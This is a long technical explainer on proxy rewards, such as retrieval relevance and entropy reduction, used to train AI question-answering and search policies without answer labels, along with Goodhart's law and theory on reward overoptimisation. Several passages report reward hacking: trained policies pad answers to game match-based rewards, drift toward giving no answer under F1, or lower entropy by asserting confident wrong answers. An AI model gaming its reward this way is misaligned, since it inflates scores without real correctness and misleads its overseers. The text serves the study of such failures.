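# Proxy rewards for AI decision policies without answer labels: relevance scores and entropy reduction in place of correctness

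## Decision policies, rewards and missing answer labels

An AI system that answers questions can usually reply from what it learned in training, look something up, ask the user what the question means, or give up. A decision policy is the rule, usually learned, that the system uses to choose among these actions. Learning the rule requires a reward, a number that measures how well a choice turned out. The obvious reward is correctness, but computing it requires a gold label, a trusted record of the correct answer, which is rarely available in live use. Designers therefore replace correctness with a proxy reward computed from something observable. The two most common proxies are how relevant the retrieved text looks and how much the model's uncertainty falls.

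### A question-answering assistant

An assistant may answer at once, search a collection of documents, ask the user a question, or stop without answering. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of a model when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The version trained to imitate worked examples assumed that the king was George III, searched for his death and answered 29 January 1820. The version trained with rewards searched for the king's name, found William IV, searched again and gave the correct date, 20 June 1837.

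Searching here means retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. One round of retrieval is often not enough. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that the second query may need a name found only in the first retrieved passage, as it does for the Hanover question.

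A decision policy needs separate conditions for asking and for stopping. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to answer when it can reliably give exactly one answer, ask when different readings of the question lead to different answers it could reliably give, and abstain when it has no reliable answer under any reading. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) adds another option for ambiguous questions, which is to list an answer for each reading in a single reply.

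### From one decision to a sequence

The simplest formal version is the contextual bandit, in which the system sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, use it to choose among five ways of rewriting a question before a model answers it. Their context is a list of 17 linguistic features of the question, and the policy π turns that context into a probability for each action. The best policy has the highest expected reward:

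V(π) = E[r(x, a)], where x is the context and π supplies the action a.

If answering immediately earned an average reward of 0.4 and searching first earned 0.7, a policy that searched half the time would have an expected reward of 0.55. Cho and colleagues preferred a bandit to a multi-step formulation because most of the exchanges they considered consist of a single question. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) also treats the decision to search as a bandit problem, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each retrieval call and another for the delay.

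Reinforcement learning covers the case where one choice changes the next. In *GTA-RAG* (2026), the context begins as the question alone. At each turn, the policy writes some reasoning and then either a query or a final answer. After a query, the system adds the retrieved documents to the context and the policy chooses again. The run, or rollout, ends when the policy gives an answer or uses up its budget of actions. Expected reward is now an average over whole rollouts, and a single reward at the end applies to every choice in the rollout.

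### The true objective and the proxy

Let the true reward R be 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The average of such a quantity is a probability, so the true objective is

J(π) = E[R] = P(the final answer is correct).

The proxy is a separate function, R̃. Its inputs may include the question, the documents, the model's own samples and the user's reaction, but never the gold label. Training on the proxy raises E[R̃] but does not necessarily raise J. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that a usable proxy must at least correlate positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that some base policy produces. This condition does not cover behaviour the base policy never showed, which training tends to produce. Goodhart's law applies here: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

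J also gives stopping the same zero reward as a wrong answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for search agents, where the output is an answer or an abstention and the reward depends only on whether it matches the gold label. A policy trained this way loses nothing by guessing. A designer who prefers abstentions to wrong answers has to give them different rewards. With 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for stopping, answering has a higher expected reward than stopping only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

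### Entropy, with one calculation

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one outcome is certain. Suppose that before any search the model answers 1837 in half of its samples, and 1820 and 1830 in a quarter each. Then H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it answers 1837 in 90% of samples and 1820 in 10% after a search, H falls to about 0.47 bits.

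The difference, 1.03 bits, is the entropy reduction, which Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the realised information gain in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. The calculation is attractive because it needs no gold label, but it does not measure correctness, and the figure would be the same if the 90% had gone to 1820. Real answers also vary in wording, so Hu and colleagues first group those that mean the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups (semantic entropy).

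### How a reward changes the model

Policy-gradient training samples rollouts from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Jayadas and colleagues use a common form, Group Relative Policy Optimization, with five rollouts per question. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether training makes the rollout more or less likely, and how strongly. If one rollout of five is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the right one gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The update excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

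The training objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's, averaged over text the new model writes. The penalty is multiplied by a small weight, which Jayadas and colleagues set to 0.001. When Song and colleagues trained one model with the weight at zero, it occasionally produced nonsense late in training. With a proxy reward, the penalty also keeps the policy near the behaviour for which the designer had some reason to trust the proxy.

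### Why the labels are missing

The most obvious reason answer labels are missing is cost, because someone has to look up and verify each answer. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) models this limit mathematically as a fixed budget of labels.

Outcomes can also arrive late or not at all. Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni (2020), in *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards*, give the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment for a patient who does not come back. They add that a user who ignores an advertisement may have disliked it or lost the connection.

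Many questions are open-ended. A request to assess the reign of William IV, for example, has no single correct answer to compare a response against. *DeepResearcher* (2025) scored answers by word overlap because its datasets had short gold answers, and noted that long-form answers might need a more sophisticated scoring method.

Private queries are even harder to label. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's social chat models, describes checks that keep identifying information out of annotation and training. These checks protect users but may also remove details needed to judge whether a reply was right.

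Finally, some tasks exceed the labellers' skill. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had annotators check 110 model revisions of answers to hard prompts, including software and mathematics problems. The annotators set aside 16 that they could not judge.

### Three cases of missing labels

With **no labels at all**, the system learns from questions alone. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) rewards each sampled answer by the share of its group that agrees with it, so if five of eight samples give 1837, each of those five receives 0.625. The majority-vote reward is similar but goes only to the most common answer. Every response in the required format also receives a flat 1, so score differences among well-formed responses depend only on how often the model gives each answer.

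**Labels in training but not in deployment.** The developer trains the policy on a public dataset with known answers, then releases it to users whose questions have none. *SEEDS* (2026) uses labels to reward both correct final answers and the opening of useful documents. On one dataset, useful documents are those that contain the gold answer, and on another they are those that annotators listed as support. Hu and colleagues also need labels in training, because their reward depends on how much probability the model assigns to the gold answer. None of these labels exist after release. The policy may still work well on users' questions, but nobody can observe that directly, and any further learning from those questions needs a proxy reward.

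*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) trains research agents that receive a proxy quality score after each decision and earn a reward whenever they improve on their best score so far. The gold evaluation runs only after the final submission and may rank results differently from the proxy score.

When labels are few, it matters which cases get them. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) compared ways of allocating the same labelling budget in small artificial problems and found large differences in the resulting policies. Missing rewards can also be estimated, and Bouneffouf and colleagues did this by replacing each one with an average from similar contexts. With 75% of rewards missing, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 89.6% on an advertising dataset but fell from 88.0% to 83.7% at best on the Covertype dataset. They attribute the difference to whether the contexts form real clusters, since the quality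 of each estimate depends on how similar the contexts really are.

### Even a gold reward is a proxy

A gold label does not settle whether an answer is correct, because a program still has to compare two pieces of text. Exact match gives 1 only if the answer and the label are the same after minor tidying. Containment match gives 1 if the label appears anywhere in the answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words: twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the label. For the Hanover question, where the label is "20 June 1837", the three rules give these scores:

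| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| William IV died on 20 June 1837 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 June 1820 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| George III died 29 January 1820, George IV 26 June 1830, William IV 20 June 1837 | Does not choose | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |

Under F1 a wrong date beats a correct sentence. Containment gives full marks to a list of guesses.

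Policies learn to exploit these gaps during training. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, taught models to search by having a second language model simulate the search engine. In preliminary experiments with an exact-match reward, the policy often wrote excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. They called this reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its reward without improving at the real task, and switched to F1, which penalizes superfluous words. Their explanation is a little puzzling, since a strict exact match gives a padded answer no reward. Song and colleagues saw padding when they rewarded responses for containing the correct answer, and shorter responses under exact match. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes containment as a common test of correctness for open-domain questions, so the ZeroSearch reward may have been looser than a strict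 exact match.

F1 can also fail as a reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on F1 averaged 0.391 on exact match over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.422 for one trained on exact match. Missing and wrong answers both earned zero, and the F1 policy increasingly gave no answer. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for skipping the search and 0.1 for skipping the answer raised the average to 0.429.

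Jayadas and colleagues got the opposite ranking with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. At equal training length, the exact-match reward came last under all three random seeds, averaging 0.271 against 0.305 and 0.307 for two versions of F1. They suspect the zero-advantage problem, because a small model is so rarely exactly right that whole groups of rollouts score zero. One of their F1 versions also gave a reward of 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer. In their longest set of runs, this version reached the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches.

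Numeric values are also hard to score by exact match. In the chemistry tasks of *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), only 57% of them matched the gold value exactly, though 92% were within 1% of it.

A carefully measured proxy can come close to correctness for some kinds of questions. Cho and colleagues combined a judge model's verdict with two text-similarity scores and compared the result with 1,000 human labels. The combined score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 97% of the time. But all three components are computed against reference answers, so the score can't be used without them.

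### What a system can observe without a gold label

When there is no reference answer, a reward can still use relevance, entropy or agreement. A relevance score measures how well a document matches a query. *Reward-RAG* (2024) computes it as the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent them. Entropy and agreement are both computed from the model's own answers. Agreement can favor wrong answers. In one test in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the majority answer was correct on only 35% of prompts, although the training update was still close to the one that gold labels would have given.

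User feedback is the only one of the four that comes from a person, and it is hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs its scoring model not to treat sarcasm, silence, moving on or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts. The CharacterFlywheel developers tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They used these to select training examples and left their use in reinforcement learning an open question.

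Users' written feedback can still help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, in real conversations, showing a model the user's complaint raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89%, and from 26% to 53% for a smaller model. These figures are approximate because the judge model that counted the fixes agreed only weakly with human checkers on this material. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

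Hand-built proxies in retrieval systems can also be brittle when the type of task or the mix of questions changes, according to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026).

| Signal | What the system observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely a document matches the query | Whether the document is accurate, contains the answer, or helps the model |
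| Entropy | How spread out the model's possible answers are | Whether the favoured answer is the right one |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model repeats an answer | Mistakes that the samples share |
| User feedback | Replies, ratings, continuing or leaving | Errors the user cannot spot, and the views of users who say nothing |

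## How optimisation separates a proxy from the true objective

A relevance score or an entropy reduction may track correctness well on the documents and answers a system ordinarily produces. Training shifts the system towards outputs that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. Whether the true reward then keeps rising, levels off or falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy and on how strongly training optimises the proxy.

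### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy metric. In their basic model, a decision-maker cannot observe the goal and accepts only cases whose metric exceeds a threshold. For a question-answering assistant, the cases might be retrieved documents, the metric each document's relevance score, and the goal how much the document helps the model.

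Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus random error, because selecting for a high metric also selects for positive error. Of 100 passages about the House of Hanover, the one with the highest score is probably useful, but its score is probably also raised by wording it happens to share with the query. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law, because some error is expected whenever a correlation is imperfect.

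Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects cases unlike those in which the relationship between the proxy and the objective was observed. The proxy may be a simplification that works only in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change outside that range. For example, a retriever that does well on ordinary web pages could score a quiz page above every encyclopedia entry if the page repeats the question "When did the last Hanoverian king die?" ten times, even though it never gives the date.

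Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Normally the model's entropy falls because it has read the answer, and reading the answer also makes the model correct. A policy that writes "the answer is certainly 1820" in its reasoning lowers the entropy directly, so the fall is no longer evidence of correctness. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They also describe interventions on a common cause of the metric and the goal, or on a link between them.

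Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims, such as a site owner who stuffs a page with keywords because the assistant ranks pages by relevance. The related cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A policy trained on a proxy is more like the breeders than the site owner, because the designer supplied the incentive.

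### Selecting on a noisy score

As an example of the regressional case, suppose a document's usefulness V follows a standard normal distribution and its relevance score is P = V + N, where N is independent standard normal noise. The correlation between score and usefulness is then about 0.71. The system fetches 100 documents and gives the model the one with the highest score.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so choosing directly by usefulness would give a document with an average usefulness of 2.51. The score has a variance of 2, so the highest score averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Half of that variance comes from usefulness, so a document with score p has an expected usefulness of p/2. On average, the document with the highest score therefore has a usefulness of 1.77, and the other 1.77 points of its score are noise.

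Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both terms are normal with mean zero,

E[V | P = p] = p × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)).

The expected value always rises with the score. In the example, searching 1,000 documents instead of 100 raises the average usefulness of the chosen one from 1.77 to 2.29. If the true reward falls during optimisation, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

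*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy for regressional error. Here that means halving every score, which doesn't change which document ranks first but can change whether the policy searches at all. A policy that searches only when it expects a document worth more than 2 would search if it used the raw figure of 3.55, but not if it used the corrected figure of about 1.8.

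### A few bad documents at the top

Now let one document in 200 resemble the quiz page. Its usefulness is 0, no better than a document picked at random, but its score is 8. The other documents behave as before, with scores that have a standard deviation of 1.41, so an ordinary document almost never reaches 8. If even one bad page is among the n candidates, the system picks it. The probability that there is none is 0.995ⁿ, which gives

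E[V] = 0.995ⁿ × mₙ / √2,

where mₙ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Candidates | Chance of no bad page | Expected usefulness of the chosen document | Expected score of the chosen document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1.03 | 2.46 |
| 40 | 82% | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.07 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 7.98 |

Usefulness peaks just below 40 candidates and then falls almost to zero, while the score keeps rising. The bad pages are hard to notice beforehand because they reduce the correlation between score and usefulness only from 0.71 to 0.66, and a random sample of 100 documents would more likely than not contain none of them.

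This kind of single peak is typical of best-of-n selection, in which a system generates or fetches n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in only one direction as selection becomes stronger or changes direction exactly once. It calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

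### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might look for a proxy with no such threshold. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy change raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable, and the proxy is safe under any training method.

Ranking the available actions correctly is not enough to make a proxy unhackable. Suppose an assistant has three options, with these average relevance rewards and accuracies:

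| Action | Relevance reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 40% |
| Search once | 0.5 | 60% |
| Search twice | 1 | 70% |

The proxy ranks the actions correctly, but a policy can also choose between them at random. For example, it can answer at once 45% of the time and search twice 55% of the time, which earns a relevance reward of 0.55 and an accuracy of 56.5%. Switching from always searching once to this mixture raises the relevance reward but lowers accuracy. Such cases are impossible only if accuracy is a linear function of the relevance reward.

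Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can all vary slightly and independently. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or nearly deterministic, does not avoid this result, because those sets also contain open sets.

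If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms are equally valuable, and the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A developer who compares a handful of finished assistants is choosing from a finite set, while one who trains a language model usually is not.

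The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that is a fixed function of state and action. A relevance score from a frozen retriever fits these assumptions reasonably well, since a language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context. The theorem then implies that relevance is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as correctness does.

Entropy rewards often break the theorem's assumption that the reward is fixed. If the system computes entropy from the answers of the model it is training, the same document gets a different reward as the model changes. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but a policy can still hack the reward, because entropy also falls when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Computing entropy with a frozen copy of the model would satisfy the assumption but wouldn't remove this problem.

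A proxy can be hackable even if training never hacks it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training is very unlikely to reach. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which are usually harmless. They conclude that designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

### Staying close to a base policy

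*Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. This leads to a more forgiving definition of hacking, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

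In the example with bad pages, picking from 1,000 candidates does slightly better than picking at random, so it does not count as hacking under this definition. If the bad pages misled the model and had a usefulness of −1 instead of 0, the correlation would still be 0.63, but the expected usefulness at 1,000 candidates would be −0.98. Medicine has a similar problem called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker that correlates with health but still harms patients.

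The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r the correlation between the two rewards,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. A designer can safely raise true reward as long as the proxy gain exceeds the penalty for moving.

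For best-of-n selection on a continuous score, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. In the example with normal noise only, choosing from five documents gives a proxy gain of 1.16 and a penalty of 0.94, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.31, while the actual gain is 0.82. With 13 or more candidates, the theorem guarantees no gain, although the actual gain keeps growing. The bound is this cautious because it uses only the correlation, which could be the same even if some of the highest-scoring documents were bad.

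The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything to which the base policy gives zero probability. Language models usually satisfy this, since they give every possible next word some probability. The formula also requires r, which can be estimated from a sample of the base policy's behaviour labelled with true rewards. A modest set of gold labels could be enough for a fixed relevance score. An entropy reward is computed from the changing model, so a correlation measured before training may no longer hold halfway through.

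*Correlated Proxies* also argues for replacing the usual Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty with a χ² penalty. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. If the new policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is only 6.9, so the KL penalty can be fairly small even for nonsense that the base policy would almost never write.

The experiments also compared penalties on individual actions with penalties on a policy's overall distribution of states and actions (its occupancy measure). In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy weighted the cost of insulin above the patient's health. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599.0. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base. The best χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6,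 close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels.

For a chatbot, one complete response counts as one decision, and the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent. In this setting, the base policy scored 16.37 and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, nearly as high as the 16.94 from the best χ² penalty. The insulin result may be the better guide for search agents, because they take several steps and a slightly different first query can bring back entirely different documents.

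### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how well a KL penalty limits the effect of errors in the reward, which depends on how often extreme errors occur. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

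If the rewards of the base policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs them by taking the rare outputs with a reward above t and raising their combined probability to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward for any large t. The cost in KL divergence is about

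(c/t) × log(c / (t × P(X > t))).

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, P(X > t) = 1/t³, the policy raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This takes a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For rewards above a million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), it is close to 10 nats in both cases, so aiming for rarer outputs does not reduce the divergence.

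Kwa and colleagues also prove that true utility barely changes at such a small divergence if it is light-tailed. The enormous reward is then almost entirely error, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but whether training produces them depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

One reassuring theorem shows that weakening the penalty raises expected utility without limit if error and utility are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper limit. The independence assumption is hard to relax. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of utility, but it is large for middling cases and absent for very good and very bad ones. Strict selection on such a score returns only middling cases, because only they have errors large enough to produce the highest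 scores.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar division when the measure is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated at the measure's highest values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that further optimisation then lowers the expected value of the goal.

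The heavy-tail result largely does not apply to relevance and entropy rewards. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and entropy computed from eight sampled answers can fall by at most 3 bits. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards because the result does not apply to them. Relevance scores with no upper bound, such as the raw dot product of two vectors, would need a separate check for heavy tails.

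But the reassuring theorem does not apply to them either. It requires unbounded utility, while a final answer is either right or wrong. It also requires errors that are independent of usefulness, but the quiz page scores too highly partly because it repeats the question instead of answering it. A ceiling on the reward prevents one extreme output from dominating the average, but a policy can still produce many bad outputs that reach the ceiling.

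Learned reward models also appear to have light-tailed rewards so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found roughly normal rewards for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, though the results for random text were less clear. They then searched for inputs that one of the models would score too highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by roughly 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy. They suspect that over-optimisation still occurs in practice because error and utility are dependent.

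### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another option is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this turning point geometrically. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is linear on this solid, so the proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in one direction.

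If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a face, where some action in some state has a probability of zero. For example, an assistant might reach a face when it stops asking clarifying questions about a certain kind of query. The policy can then only move along the face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each new face, where the true reward may also start to fall.

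In 30,400 data points from small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This was less common when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small. Because the environments were artificial and the rewards random, the percentage doesn't estimate how often a search agent will fail, but it does show that a bad proxy doesn't always make the true reward peak and then fall.

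The stopping rule assumes that the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate, which is half that rate for θ = 30 degrees. Up to that point, no true reward within the permitted angle can have started to fall. In the same environments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have continued to rise.

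The rule is safe only if θ is an upper limit. If θ is too small, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. The theory also assumes a finite environment with fixed rewards. A frozen relevance score meets that assumption, but estimating occupancy over all possible queries and documents would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Finding θ also requires some source of true rewards, such as expert judgement. An entropy reward that changes with the model has no fixed direction, so no single angle describes it.

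For both signals, a realistic stopping rule therefore needs some gold labels. In best-of-n selection, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a labelled audit set to estimate how true utility changes with score rank and to show when the number of candidates has become too large.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of these effects in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, which compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

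They measured distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and found different curves for the two methods of optimisation:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction in an experiment up to n = 60,000.

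"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects α with regressional error, which makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, and β with extremal error, which bends the gold reward curve downwards. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

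Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so equal KL budgets are not comparable across the two methods. Adding a KL penalty during training did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. *Correlated Proxies* later beat the base policy with a well-tuned KL penalty, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding because stopping early enough can also beat the base policy.

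Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that correcting for response length did not eliminate over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in direct training on preferences and in selection among finished responses.

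The most substantial addition concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the true rewards and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The K term limits how selective the policy can be. The M term applies because the comparisons provide no information about responses they do not include. A designer should therefore let K grow roughly in line with log(pM), since further divergence adds risk but no information.

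Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although log M fitted that proxy almost as well. The pattern remained when noise changed a third of the labels. If the peak is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

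The theory is better at explaining why gains run out than why they reverse. The proxy in the proof is the correct average of the true reward given the data, so optimising it never lowers the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong in some cases, as in the example with bad pages.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the proxy as limited information about the true reward, but reaches a harsher conclusion. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that even a small amount of information can help if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

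None of these formulas gives a KL budget for relevance or entropy rewards, because their constants were fitted to particular reward models trained on comparisons, and a model's entropy involves no comparisons. True reward can still rise to a single peak and then fall, as accuracy does when models train on their own confidence. Finding the peak for a particular assistant requires measuring true reward at several levels of optimisation, because the proxy keeps rising before and after the peak.

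## Relevance scores as a reward

A search system already scores documents by relevance to rank them, so a developer can reuse the score as a reward without any gold label. The reward works only to the extent that documents matching a query also help the model answer it.

### How a system computes relevance

The simplest method counts shared words. BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search, adds up a contribution from each query word that appears in the document:

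score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × L)

Here f is the number of times the word appears, k is a constant, often 1.2, and L is 1 for a document of average length and larger for longer ones. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is roughly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "Hanoverian" appears in 100 of a million documents and "king" appears in 50,000, their IDFs are 9.2 and 3.0, so "Hanoverian" counts three times as much.

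Repeating a word has diminishing returns. In a document of average length, a word that appears ten times contributes 1.96 times as much as a word that appears once, and more repetition can't raise this above 2.2 times. The quiz page that repeats its question therefore gains less than it would from a plain word count, but it would still score higher than a biography of William IV that never uses the word "Hanoverian".

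Embedding models, which score a document by the cosine or dot product of its vector and the query's, can match texts that use different words. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, describe the usual training method, in which each query comes with one passage marked relevant, d⁺, and several others. The loss is

−log [exp s(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s(q, d)],

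where the sum covers all the passages. It falls as the marked passage's score rises above the rest, so the model learns whatever the annotators meant by relevance.

A reranker reads the query and the document together and outputs a single number. It is usually more accurate, but it has to run once for every query-document pair, so systems apply it only to a shortlist. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, used the reranker MonoT5 to reorder the top 100 results from BM25.

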